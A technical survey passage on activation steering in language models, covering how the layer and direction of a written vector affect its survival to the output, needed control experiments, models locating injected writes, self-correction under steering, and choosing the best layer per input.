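*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* varied the vector's direction and the position where it was written separately. The experiment used GLM-5.2, a language model with 743 billion parameters, connected to an image encoder. The main test was to make the model call a dog a cat by writing into the tokens that encode the dog.

| Arm | Direction written | Position | Purpose |
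|---|---|---|---|
| Inject | Jacobian-lens direction for the target word | The object | The write under test |
| Random | Gaussian vector | The object | Tests strength alone |
| Unembedding | The word's unembedding direction | The object | Tests whether the output direction is enough |
| Class mean | Difference in means between image classes | The object | Tests the standard steering vector |
| Background | Same as inject | Rest of the image | Tests whether the place in the image matters |
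| Text position | Same as inject | The question's tokens | Tests whether the write acts on the text instead |

Each written vector was 20% as long as the average residual stream vector at the tokens it changed. With the Jacobian direction, the logit for "cat" exceeded the logit for "dog" in 22 to 24 of 24 cases (12 images at two layers each), and the generated answers changed accordingly. The other three directions succeeded in at most one case, and writing the Jacobian direction at the question's tokens succeeded in none. The steered model still named the dog's colour correctly in 11 of 12 cases, so the write had not simply destroyed its perception of the image.

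The difference in class means is the default steering vector, but at this site and strength it worked no better than noise. Although it might have worked at another strength, its connection to the concept was not enough to make it effective here.

In the same tests on three Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, steering changed at most one answer in 12 at any strength. The unsteered models answered these images correctly, and some object information was still readable from their activations using the Jacobian directions. Reading with a direction means taking its dot product with an existing activation, but writing works only if later layers respond to the addition. The Qwen3 results don't cleanly separate reading from writing, though, because reading was also much weaker in these models than in GLM-5.2.

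### Flat regions and sensitive boundaries

Random vectors often do so little partly because activations seem to lie in flat regions, where small changes hardly affect the output. Stefan Heimersheim's *Interim research report* (2024) proposed that real activations should sit on such plateaus and that pushes towards a feature should move them off sooner than random pushes. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) found such regions, with the output highly sensitive to changes at their boundaries. The regions became more distinct with training and with model size.

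*Activation plateaus*, a 2025 study of GPT-2 Large, traced where these plateaus come from. It took two texts that differed only in their last token and gradually moved the early activation of one towards that of the other. For many pairs, the output stayed close to the first text's output, then switched quickly to the second's. Each additional layer flattened the plateaus and sharpened the boundary between them. Freezing the outputs of the feed-forward blocks removed the plateaus, while freezing attention had little effect. The later unit in the toy model has a similar threshold. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) observed that later layers can also shrink a disturbance as it travels through them.

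Whether computed directions leave these regions sooner than random ones depends partly on which random directions are used. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), Lee and Heimersheim found that earlier experiments had mixed a write with a partial ablation, because pushing an activation towards another one also subtracts some of the original. They instead used the difference between two unrelated activations. These real differences had almost the same effect as differences between random vectors with the same covariance (the same pattern of variation across coordinates), and both moved the output more than ordinary Gaussian directions. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) found an advantage for real differences over covariance-matched ones from layer 3 of GPT-2 onwards, but it measured gradients, which describe only very small pushes.

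Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) ran the most direct test on newer models in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They rotated activations at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B by a set angle, kept their norm fixed, and measured the change near the end of the network. At every angle, contrastive vectors for wealth and gender produced a larger change than Gaussian directions on at least 63% of the 30 prompts. In this sense computed directions leave the flat region sooner, but far from always. The KL comparison on GPT-2-XL gave the opposite ordering, so neither ordering holds for every model and vector.

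Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then asked whether the model treats these directions as special or merely as sensitive. They compared pure directions with mixtures of two and fitted an exponent p. For two equally sensitive directions, their formula gives

sin(angle for an even mixture) = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) × sin(angle for one direction)

where each angle is the one at which the response crosses a fixed threshold. With p = 2, the mixture crosses it as soon as the pure directions do. The median was 2.30 for contrastive directions, so an even mixture has to go about 5% further. For random directions and for averaged differences between randomly paired activations, p was about 2. The contrastive result held in six models.

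The 5% is small, but it may be an underestimate, because the exponent p fell towards 2 when the researchers rotated directions away from the known features of a small artificial network. But p cannot identify features by itself, because in preliminary searches some directions with a high p did not behave like features.

### The controls a write needs

A steering experiment can separate content from disturbance with a handful of additional runs.

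1. Match the norm, and report the angle by which each vector turns the stream. Vectors of equal length can turn it by different amounts: a random vector in 4,096 dimensions has a typical cosine of only 1/√4096, or 0.016, with the stream, while a computed one may overlap with it much more.
2. Write every vector at the same site and on the same prompts.
3. Use many random draws. If the steering vector were no different in kind from the controls, it would beat a single draw half the time and all of 20 draws about 5% of the time. Some draws should have the covariance of real activations or come from shuffled labels.
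4. Add a vector for an unrelated concept, computed by the same recipe. An opposing concept is useful too. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, a direction for Paris had to raise Paris words relative to Tokyo words, the Tokyo direction had to reverse this, and random directions had to do neither.
5. Measure the damage to fluency and to other abilities at every strength. When Turner and colleagues steered the model OPT from positive to negative film reviews, the success rate rose from 17.5% to 43.2%, but perplexity under a separate model rose from about 9 to 24. Raj limited the loss on three knowledge and reasoning benchmarks and then retested the chosen settings on new data. With a limit of one percentage point, 37.5% of the nonzero settings kept both their steering effect and their benchmark scores, and with three points, 72.7% did. Some settings that passed still harmed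 abilities outside those benchmarks.

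## How much of a write reaches the output

To find out how much of a steering vector reaches the last layer, a researcher runs the model with and without the write and subtracts the unsteered final state from the steered one. The difference contains what remains of the vector plus the later layers' response to it.

Two sets of measurements seem to disagree about what happens to a write before it reaches the output. In a small GPT-2-style model, writes at late layers kept their direction much better than writes at early layers. Llama 3.1 8B, however, could identify where a write had been made only if it was made at an early layer.

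### Survival and spill in a 12-layer model

The first set comes from Oskin, who trained a model with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2. It has 12 layers, 124 million parameters and a stream of 768 numbers. In each run, Oskin added a direction w just before one layer, at 10% of the token positions. The added vector was a tenth as long as the median residual stream at that depth. If Δ is the resulting change in the stream on arrival at the final normalisation, the two measures are

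survival = cos(Δ, w) at the written positions

spill = (median ‖Δ‖ at the other positions) / (median ‖Δ‖ at the written positions)

A survival of 1 means the final change points exactly along the written direction, and 0 means the change is at right angles to that direction. A spill of 0 means only the written positions changed.

Oskin compared four kinds of direction:

- A private direction is drawn at random, so training gave no part of the model a reason to use it.
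- A layer-native direction is the average state that a particular token produces at that layer.
- A working-state direction is one along which the stream at that layer varies most, with the part that matters to the readout removed.
- A readout direction is a token's unembedding direction minus the average over the vocabulary.

Depth mattered far more than the kind of direction. Survival was 0.11 for a write before layer 2. For a write before layer 11, the last layer (counting from zero), it was between 0.33 and 0.81, depending on the direction. Spill fell from 0.40 to 0.04 over the depth of the model. An early write has many attention blocks ahead of it, each of which can carry part of the change to later tokens, while a write before layer 11 has only one. The results were almost the same in a second model with a different activation function, where survival was 0.10 before layer 2 and 0.39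 before the last layer.

The private direction survived best at every depth, so Oskin uses it as a baseline. The further another direction's survival falls below that baseline, the more the model has reacted to that direction. By this standard, at seven of the eight depths tested, the model hardly reacted to layer-native directions and reacted most to working-state directions.

A strong reaction may not show up in the next token. Oskin also measured what share of the final change's length lay within the 64 main directions of the unembedding matrix. For a random vector in 768 dimensions, the expected share is √(64/768), or 0.29. Three of the four kinds of direction stayed close to that, at 0.23 to 0.30. For the fourth, readout directions, the share rose from 0.27 for early writes to 0.43 for late ones.

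Readout directions were also an exception at the end of the model. Moving the write from just before layer 10 to just before layer 11 lowered their survival by 0.122, while the other three kinds survived much better. Oskin interprets this as the last layer responding to content that is already in the form of a token prediction and using it up. So even a write one layer from the end can change substantially before the readout.

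None of the four kinds is a difference in means. A steering vector probably overlaps with several of them, so how much of it reaches the output has to be measured for each model.

### What a falling cosine can mean

Oskin added a direction before layer 3 and compared it with the resulting change at every later depth. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.89 after one layer, 0.70 after three and 0.25 after nine.

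It would be easy to conclude that three quarters of the write had disappeared, but a cosine of 0.25 is compatible with full preservation. Suppose the write has length 1 and is still completely there, and later layers have added a response of length 3.87 at right angles to it. The cosine is then

1 / √(1² + 3.87²) = 0.25

By the same formula, if the write is fully preserved, a survival of 0.11 implies a response nine times as long as the write, and a survival of 0.81 implies one 0.72 times as long.

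The projection shows whether the write has shrunk. It is the dot product of Δ with the unit vector along the write, and dividing it by the length of the original write gives a relative value. A value of 1 means that the stream has changed along the written direction by exactly the amount added. A value below 1 means that later layers have cancelled part of the write, and a value above 1 means that they have reinforced it. The two measures can differ, as the toy model with four numbers in its stream shows.

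| Case | Change at the last layer | Cosine with the write | Relative projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No response | (2, 0, −2, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Later unit connected | (4, 0, −2, −2) | 0.87 | 1.50 |
| Later unit with its output reversed | (0, 0, −2, 2) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Long response at right angles | Write plus 3.87 times its length | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The cosine drops in each of the last three cases, but the write loses strength only where the unit's output is reversed. The write with the lowest cosine in the table keeps its full strength.

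Oskin's results are consistent with full preservation of the write but don't prove it, because survival and spill don't include the projection. Oskin assumes preservation by default because layers only add to the stream, but what they add can still cancel part of the write.

Oskin tested whether the response to a write can be predicted from the rotation between the states of neighbouring layers, which is 10 to 18 degrees in this model (81 degrees between the first two layers). The written vector mostly did not turn with the states. Three layers after the write, the change had a cosine of 0.70 with the original vector and 0.60 with a rotated copy. The rotation added only a small contribution of its own, and no map that Oskin fitted could predict the direction of the response. In one 36-layer model of unusual shape, the original vector also matched better than the rotated copy from layer 7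 to layer 31. Survival and spill have been measured only in small models, and a response has far more layers in which to build up in an 80-layer model.

### A write needs a component that responds to it

A direction can reach the final layer intact and still have no effect on the output. If it hardly overlaps with the unembedding directions of the relevant tokens, it can affect their scores only through a later component whose input weights overlap with it.

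Oskin tested this by building such a component from a feed-forward unit at layer 10. The write was applied at layer 8, at 10% of positions as before. Oskin set the unit's input weights to match the change that the write caused at layer 10, and its output weights to promote an unrelated target token. A threshold kept the unit inactive at the other positions.

| Condition | Promotion of the target token |
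|---|---|
| Reading unit alone | 1.0× |
| Write alone | 1.1× |
| Write and reading unit together | 3.5× |

The combination raised the model's prediction error by 0.13 nats (units based on natural logarithms). It worked best with the private direction, which training did not push any part of the model to use. This suggests another way to interpret the random controls in steering experiments. A random vector may reach the last layer largely intact but leave the text unchanged because few components respond to it consistently.

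The model also has room for such a signal, because its stream varies mainly along about 170 to 195 of its 768 dimensions, largely the same ones at every depth. Oskin also installed an attention component at layer 8 that marked the word "did" with a private direction, and a unit at layer 10 that promoted "good" in response. At the marked positions, "good" rose from rank 920 to rank 3 among all tokens. At other positions it fell slightly, from 1,751 to 1,816. The circuit worked better when Oskin had measured the signal on arrival more accurately. It separated marked from unmarked positions by a factor of 71.6 when the measurement used the full sample, but only 5.1 when it used two positions.

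Steering normally has to rely on components that training has already produced. Oskin tested that case too, with no new components at all. A unit's activation depends on the dot product of its input weights with the normalised stream, so those weights indicate which write will drive it:

write direction = (w ⊙ g) − average of its entries

Here w is the vector of the unit's input weights, g is the vector of the normalisation's learned gains, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. Subtracting the average removes a part that layer normalisation would discard anyway. Dividing by the gains instead of multiplying by them gives a direction that suppresses the unit.

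Oskin wrote this direction at layer 8 for a unit at layer 10 whose output favours the word "around". The unit's activation rose by 24.1 standard deviations, and "around" went from rank 1,116 to rank 32, at a cost of 0.049 nats. To check that the effect ran through this unit, Oskin repeated the write with the unit's output weights set to zero. The same write now moved the word only from rank 981 to 869. The share of the effect that passed through the unit is therefore

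1 − (981 − 869) / (1,116 − 32) = 0.90

Over twelve units, the figure was 0.86 with the direction taken from the weights. It fell to 0.55 when Oskin estimated the direction from the unit's activations. A random direction changed neither the unit nor the word.

This is strong evidence that a write can work by driving a particular trained component two layers later. However, Oskin chose units whose output clearly favours one token, which makes the effect easy to see. A steering vector for a broad concept such as honesty presumably acts on many units, so its effect would be much harder to trace.

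### Asking a model where the write happened

*Detecting the Disturbance* studied writes in Llama 3.1 8B by asking the model about them. In the simplest test, the researchers wrote a concept vector into the tokens of one sentence and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought. Writing at layer 0 with strength 5 shifted the answer towards "yes" 97.3% of the time.

A control showed that this shift came from a general inclination to say yes, not from detection. The researchers made the same writes but asked questions whose answer is plainly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. At layer 0 and strength 5, the write raised "yes" relative to "no" by 3.22 logits on these questions, compared with 3.19 on the question about the injection. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999. The same error could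 occur in any steering experiment that scores yes-or-no answers, and asking a few unrelated questions is enough to catch it.

*Detecting the Disturbance* therefore used a task in which a general preference for "yes" could not help. The researchers gave the model ten numbered sentences, wrote the vector into the tokens of one, and asked for that sentence's number. They did this for each sentence in turn, so a preference for a particular number could not raise the score either. The best accuracy was 88%, for writes at layer 2 with strength 5, compared with 10% by chance. Accuracy was 76% at layer 3 with strength 5, and 65% at layer 4 with strength 8. For writes at layer 11 or later, the model did no better than chance.

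The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model had to pick which of two sentences had received the stronger write and guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy reached 83% for writes at layer 3 with strengths of 3 and 7, but averaged 47% for writes at layers 15 to 30.

These results don't separate the effect of depth from that of relative strength, because the strengths are raw lengths and this model's stream is more than a hundred times as long at the last layer as at the first. The later layers still failed in the locating task at strengths up to 20, so weak writes are unlikely to be the whole reason for the failure.

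A newer experiment avoids most of this problem. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) ran a version with nine sentences on OLMo 3 32B, a 64-layer model, and scaled each write to the typical norm of the stream at its layer. At four times that norm, the model identified the right sentence in 89.6% of cases when the write was at layer 0 and 37.7% when it was at layer 6, compared with 11.1% by chance. Early writes therefore keep their advantage at equal relative strength, and accuracy drops steeply within the first tenth of the model. But a write this large is far stronger than most steering, and the researchers chose layer 0 and this strength because those settings gave the best answers.

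### Why the locating task favours early writes

In the locating task, the write covers the tokens of one sentence, but the answer comes at the end of the prompt. Even if the written direction survives, attention has to carry some trace of it to the last token, and later layers then have to turn that trace into the right digit.

*Detecting the Disturbance* followed both steps in a version with five sentences and a write at layer 2. It measured which sentence gained the most attention from the last token in each attention head. In layer 3, directly after the write, this was the right sentence for all 32 heads every time. It was still the right sentence in 67% to 97% of cases in layers 4 to 8, but the average for layers 20 to 31 was 37%, against 20% by chance. The answer formed more slowly, with the logit lens giving the right number in 28% of cases at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer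 20.

A write at layer 20 comes too late for most of this. In Oskin's terms, it has low spill, which is a disadvantage if the answer has to appear at another position. Its survival can still be high, because the written vector can stay almost unchanged on the tokens of sentence 4 even when hardly any of it reaches the last token, where the model answers. Most steering avoids this problem by writing at every generated token or at the end of the prompt, so the change is already where the model makes its next prediction. The failure of late writes in the locating task is therefore weak evidence against late steering.

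Even when the trace arrives, the model may not use it. Rubin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the sentence number from the stream at the last token. After 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, the probe was 98.3% accurate at layer 24, while the model's own answers were still at chance. By the end of pretraining, the probe's accuracy was 99.1% and the model's had reached 89.6%. The model learned to use the information in its answers only after the probe could already read it.

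Even random attention weights can spread a trace of a strong write through the text. In untrained networks with random weights, writes eight times the typical norm let a probe find the right sentence in 31.5% of cases just after the list and 21.5% after another 256 tokens, compared with 11.5% and 10.9% without a write. Finding a write at the output position with a probe is therefore weak evidence that the write affects the output. In the 12-layer model, the signal had almost no effect until Oskin added a reading unit that used it.

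### Evidence that later layers cancel part of a write

*Detecting the Disturbance* offers a second explanation for why late writes fail, which is that the stream recovers from them. As evidence, it reports that the cosine between the altered and unaltered streams returned towards 1 in later layers, and that the projection of the change onto the written direction decayed roughly exponentially.

The rising cosine is weak evidence of cancellation, because it would rise even if later layers cancelled nothing. If a stream and a write both have length 1 and are at right angles, the cosine between the altered and unaltered streams is 0.71. If later layers then add the same content to both streams until the unaltered one has length 100, the cosine rises above 0.9999, although the write is still intact.

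The falling projection is much better evidence. A response at right angles to the write cannot lower the projection, so if the projection falls at the written positions, later layers have added something that points against the write. But the description of the measurement doesn't specify which positions it covers, and the related tests used very strong writes for such early layers. Llama may cancel less of a write at the strengths people use for steering.

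A late write leaves too few layers to move the information and form an answer, which explains its failure better than recovery does. Recovery is gradual, and a write at layer 20 passes through fewer layers than one at layer 2, so recovery should cancel less of it.

Results from another kind of model make partial cancellation plausible. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) steered diffusion language models, which produce text by repeatedly refining a noisy version of it. It used probes to read the model's internal estimate of how far the refinement had progressed. After a write at layer 6, the readings returned almost to their unsteered values by the final blocks. Writes towards extreme values were harder to correct and left a lasting difference. The probes measure only this estimate, not the whole written vector, so the vector could have survived in a form they do not detect.

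The results from the two models are therefore compatible. A cosine can fall because the response grows, because the write shrinks, or both. A researcher can tell these apart from a single steered run by recording three lengths at every later layer: the whole change, its projection onto the write, and the part at right angles to the write. These lengths should be recorded separately for written and unwritten positions, since only the written ones start with a copy of the vector.

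### Vectors trained at different depths

If early writes change so much on the way to the output, an early steering vector might gradually turn into the vector that would have worked at a later layer. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* tested this by using reinforcement learning to train a separate vector for each layer to improve mathematical reasoning, and using one vector at a time.

In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 28 layers, the choice of layer made little difference. Without steering, the model averaged 14.3% on six mathematics benchmarks. With one vector at any layer from 0 to 26 except 23 and 24, it scored between 35.1% and 40.1%. Steering at the last layer gave 29.4%, and training all the model's weights gave 43.8%. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering raised the score from 11.7% to between 20.1% and 24.7% at every layer except the last, where the score was 14.7%.

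The similar scores did not come from one vector carried forward through the model. In Qwen, the change caused by the layer-14 vector had a cosine similarity of 0.53 with the vector trained for layer 15, 0.18 with the one for layer 18, and 0.09 with the one for layer 22. The change also became more dependent on context. For the layer-0 vector, the cosine similarity between each token's change and the average change fell from 0.96 at the next layer to 0.31 at layer 25, then rose to 0.57 at the last layer.

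That final rise is consistent with the average changes the researchers measured at the last layer. There, the vectors from earlier layers had all changed the stream in similar directions, with cosines of at least 0.75, while the last-layer vector had a cosine of about 0.21 with the others. Different writes can evidently follow different paths through the model and still change the output in similar ways, as one would expect if the later layers amplify only a few directions. A researcher who compared the vectors only in the middle of the model would miss this similarity.

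The steering vectors for the last two layers work differently. The last-layer vector mainly makes a few opening words more likely, such as "To" in Qwen. The vector one layer earlier works mostly through the final feed-forward block, and it favours symbols that structure a calculation and words about process, as well as "To". When the researchers let this earlier vector bypass the last layer, it was only about as useful as the last-layer vector, so much of its advantage came from how the last layer responded to it.

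A vector can also lose its effect without being cancelled, if it stays in the residual stream but the next block receives too little of it. This happened at layers 23 and 24 of Qwen, where steering raised the score only to about 21%. The researchers traced the problem to the normalisation at the entrance to layer 25, and adding the layer-24 vector just after that step restored most of the performance.

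Training adapted each of these vectors to the layers above it, an advantage that a difference in means lacks. Their equal performance across depth therefore shows that effective writes exist at most layers of these two models, at least for mathematical reasoning, but not that computing a vector from examples would produce one.

### Correction after the text has started

The effects described so far occur within one pass through the layers. In longer answers, a write can also affect later text indirectly, because the model's output becomes part of its input. Even if a write completely controls the next few words, those words may then influence what the model generates.

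McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found such reactions by steering models towards irrelevant topics while they answered 38 requests for explanations. They took their directions from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into a large set of features, and added one to the activations at every generated token. In one example, they asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain how to calculate a probability while steering it towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then, with the steering still active, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation. Another language model scored the first attempt at 0 out of 100 and the second at 75.

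Steered models rarely restarted an answer and improved it. The 70-billion-parameter model restarted in 7.4% of its steered answers and improved in 3.8%. Four smaller models from the Llama and Gemma families, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, improved in fewer than 1%. None of 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart. Steering the large model with ordinary contrastive vectors computed from Wikipedia text gave a similar improvement rate of 3.6%, so the effect is not limited to sparse autoencoders. The researchers could not tell whether size, architecture or training caused the difference between models. They counted only explicit restarts, so the figures exclude answers that drifted back to the topic without comment.

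Off-topic text alone can trigger a restart, so a restart doesn't by itself show that the model detects the write in its own activations. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by giving the opening of a steered answer to the same model without steering. The unsteered model corrected itself in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, against 2% to 3% for comparable steered runs. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering.

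Why the model then stays on topic is less clear. For 447 corrected answers, the researchers compared how relevant the text was under continued steering in three conditions:

| Text before the steered continuation | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| On-topic text of matching length, written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own correction | 54.5 |

Recent on-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the wording of the correction, since a sentence that admits a mistake could be a stronger cue than ordinary on-topic text. It could also come from internal mechanisms that counteract the write. The researchers found 26 features that responded differently to matched and mismatched answers, and setting them to zero lowered the rate of successful correction from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random features with similar activity did not lower it. But some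 of the 26 features were more active on off-topic text and others were less active, and most corrections still happened without them. The features therefore contribute to the behaviour but are hardly a dedicated detector of steering.

Successful corrections were most common when the write was just below the strength at which the first attempt typically scored 30 out of 100. Weaker writes gave the model little to correct, and stronger ones left it repeating itself. The prompt had a larger effect than the strength of the write. Adding an instruction to stop and get back on track after going off topic raised the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%, and the share with a successful correction from 3.8% to 14.8%. A vector that looks effective on the next token can therefore have a much weaker effect on a complete answer, depending partly on the prompt.

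## Steering tried at every layer

A steering vector alone gives little indication of how later layers will respond to it, so most researchers choose the layer by experiment. They steer at each layer in turn and keep the one that works best. The result of this layer sweep depends heavily on which steering strengths, scores and test examples they use.

### How a sweep works

The direction for a concept changes with depth, so a sweep across layers needs a separate vector for each one. The researcher writes each vector into its own layer at several strengths, then scores the text for the target behaviour and for quality.

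In *From Geometry to Behavior*, Xu (2026) steered 14 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters at every layer to find the best one for making a model explain things by analogy. Xu computed a difference in means at each layer from 600 concepts and steered each model on 100 others. A second language model rated each answer's analogy quality, fluency and relevance to the question from 1 to 5. Xu then tested the layer with the highest harmonic mean of the three ratings on 300 new concepts.

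A single low rating sharply reduces a harmonic mean. Ratings of 5, 5 and 1 have an ordinary average of 3.7 but a harmonic mean of 2.1, so steering at a layer cannot score highly if it produces fluent text with no analogy, or vivid analogies in broken sentences. On the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, steering raised the score from 3.22 to 3.94, while random vectors of the same length left it at about 3.22. Asking the model for an analogy, without steering, gave 4.54.

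Other researchers set a minimum quality instead. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) discards any setting at which the model completes fewer than 80% of its tasks. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) looks for the strongest expression of a trait among settings with a coherence score of at least 75.

Testing every strength at every layer takes many runs, so Raj searches in two stages. The first scans all layers at α = −1 and α = +1. The second tries nine strengths from −2 to 2, including zero, in a window of nine layers around the best one. For a 32-layer model, that makes 64 + 72 = 136 steered runs per behaviour instead of 256. However, the search may miss a layer that responds only to strengths beyond ±1.

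Each layer needs to be tested at several strengths because the effect of steering usually grows with strength up to a point, then collapses as the generated text breaks down. Using one fixed strength biases the comparison because it tests each layer at a different point on this curve. Scaling the added vector to the norm of the residual stream, as Xenos and colleagues do, removes much of this bias, but the best relative strength can still differ from layer to layer.

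The best coefficient differs between models. In Xu's tests, Gemma-2 peaked at a coefficient of 1.0 and collapsed from 1.5 onwards, while Qwen2.5 was still improving at 2.0, the largest value Xu tried. Comparing the models at a single coefficient would have favoured Gemma at 1.0 and Qwen at 2.0. When the best value is the largest one tried, as it was for Qwen, larger values should be tested too.

### A different best layer for each input

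An ordinary sweep gives one layer for all prompts. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) asked whether the best layer depends on the prompt. They began with a model small enough to check by hand.

It reads one of four tokens. At layer 1, the tokens have the states (1, −32), (1, 16), (0, −8) and (0, 16). Layer 2 replaces negative numbers with zero, and layer 3 turns the result into logits, from which a formula calculates how well the output matches the desired behaviour. In terms of the layer-2 state (a, b), that formula simplifies to

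u = 2a + g(b) − 1

The function g is 0 at b = 0, falls linearly to −3 at b = 4, stays there until b = 12, and then rises by 0.75 per unit, reaching 0 again at b = 16. The positive examples are the first two tokens, in equal numbers. Three quarters of the negative examples are the third token, and one quarter are the fourth. The difference in means is then (1, −6) at layer 1 and (1, 4) at layer 2.

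| Token | Score without steering | Write at layer 1 | Write at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Third | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Fourth | −1 | −2 | 4 |
| Average | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

For the first and third tokens, the second coordinate is already negative at layer 1, so layer 2 sets it to zero whether or not the write subtracts another 6. Only the helpful +1 in the first coordinate has an effect. A write at layer 2 instead raises b from 0 to 4, the bottom of the dip in g. The second and fourth tokens start at b = 16, where the layer-1 write lowers b into the dip and the layer-2 write raises it further above the dip.

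A sweep that compares averages would choose layer 2, where the write makes the score worse for two of the four tokens. Choosing the better layer for each token would give an average of 3.5. The example proves only that this can happen, and it relies on the dip, because if the score were a linear function of the layer-2 state, a write at layer 2 would change it by the same amount for every token.

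Gadgil and colleagues then ran sweeps on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, which has 40. They used 13 datasets of 1,000 two-choice questions each. Eight datasets concern personality and opinions, such as narcissism or belief in utilitarianism, and the other five concern risks from advanced AI, such as whether the model accepts a change to its goals. They computed the vectors using contrastive activation addition.

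Their score, steerability, is the slope of a straight line. For each question, they measured m(α), the log-probability of the desired answer minus that of the other answer, at the seven strengths −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Because these are symmetric around zero, the least-squares slope is

steerability = Σ α·m(α) / Σ α² = Σ α·m(α) / 7

A steerability of 1.5 means each unit of steering strength multiplies the odds of the desired answer by about 4.5. A negative value means steering lowers those odds.

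Steering at the best layer for each question instead of the best fixed layer for each dataset raised average steerability by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. The best layer for a question was on average 3.8 layers from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen, and it could be early, middle or late in the model depending on the question.

### What a predictor recovers

Running a sweep for each new prompt is impractical, and ranking the layers also requires knowing the desired answer. Gadgil and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network to predict the best layer from an embedding of the prompt, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They trained it on 40% of each dataset and tested it on 50%. They also tested it on prompts with an added instruction, in the system message or the user's message, to show or not show the behaviour.

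| Test prompts | Llama, fixed layer | Llama, predicted layer | Gain | Qwen, fixed layer | Qwen, predicted layer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same form as in training | 1.26 | 1.50 | 19% | 1.49 | 1.68 | 12% |
| System message favours the behaviour | 1.42 | 1.82 | 28% | 1.43 | 1.69 | 18% |
| System message opposes it | 1.50 | 1.90 | 27% | 1.14 | 1.47 | 29% |
| User's message favours it | 1.14 | 1.67 | 47% | 1.30 | 1.45 | 12% |
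| User's message opposes it | 1.03 | 1.17 | 14% | 0.94 | 1.15 | 23% |

On prompts of the familiar form, the predictor recovers roughly a third of the 55% gain in Llama and a seventh of the 86% gain in Qwen. Its gains are mostly larger on the altered prompts, but those prompts have no best-layer figure for comparison.

Predicting the layer helps most when the fixed layer works badly. In Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers, steering at the fixed layer moved only 52% of the questions in the intended direction, hardly better than chance, and average steerability was 0.23. Predicting the layer raised these figures to 78% and 0.99. On the two smaller models, adapting the vector helped more than adapting the layer. A method that learns a separate vector for each prompt reached a steerability of 2.10 in Llama and 1.89 in the smaller Qwen at a fixed layer, and predicting the layer as well raised these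 to 2.36 and 2.07.

### Why the best layer per input looks too good

The gap between the predictor and the best layer per question may be smaller than it looks. Rerunning the same question gives the same score, but a paraphrase might not, because the score partly depends on the exact wording. Picking the best of 32 scores for one question therefore tends to select a layer that the wording happened to favour.

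Suppose all 32 layers of Llama were equally good, with a true steerability of 1.26, and the wording of each question added independent noise with a standard deviation of one third. The highest of 32 such scores is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the true value, so the best layer would score about 1.95, an apparent gain of 55%. A standard deviation of one third is modest here, since a quarter of the questions had negative steerability at the fixed layer even though the average was 1.26.

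Noise cannot explain the whole gain, because the predictor also helps on questions it wasn't trained on. But neighbouring layers have related scores, so it is hard to calculate how much the gain is inflated. The 55% is best treated as an upper limit, and the predictor's 19% as the gain achieved in practice. Choosing the layer on one paraphrase of a question and scoring it on another would narrow the range.

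*Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (Nelwan and Wicaksono, 2026) compares the best layers for each question with the best layers for another question that had the same correct answer. The question's own layers scored higher in all twelve tests. However, they had been selected by searching all combinations using the same score, so the other question's layers could not have scored higher.

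### Steering several layers at once

Writing the vector at several layers is an option when the best one is uncertain. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) steers a block of five neighbouring layers because it found the effect spread across them. Each extra write also adds to the total steering strength, so an experiment that adds layers at full strength changes both where the vector is written and how strongly the model is steered.

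The vectors for neighbouring layers tend to point in similar directions. In Llama 3 8B, Nelwan and Wicaksono measured an average cosine of 0.65 between neighbouring layers' vectors in the middle layers, where steering worked best. If three such vectors have equal length and pass through the model unchanged, their sum is √(3 + 6 × 0.65) = 2.6 times as long as one vector. One of the two schedules they tried divides each vector by √3, which still leaves the sum about 1.5 times as long as one original vector.

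Steering at too many layers can undo the benefit. Nelwan and Wicaksono steered Llama 3 8B and Aya-Expanse 8B on yes-or-no questions about six personality traits. For one trait in Llama, the average probability of the answer that matches the trait was 81.7% without steering. Writing the vector at the single layer with the best average effect raised it to 89.2%. Writing at the best two layers gave 88.7%, and writing at the best three gave 73.6%, which is lower than without steering.

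Choosing the layers separately for each question avoided this collapse. Nelwan and Wicaksono tried all 4,960 sets of three layers on every question, then trained a ranker to choose three from the prompt alone. They left out questions where the unsteered model was already at least 99% sure of the right answer. On the rest, the ranker recovered 93% of the gain from exhaustive search in Llama and 66% in Aya.

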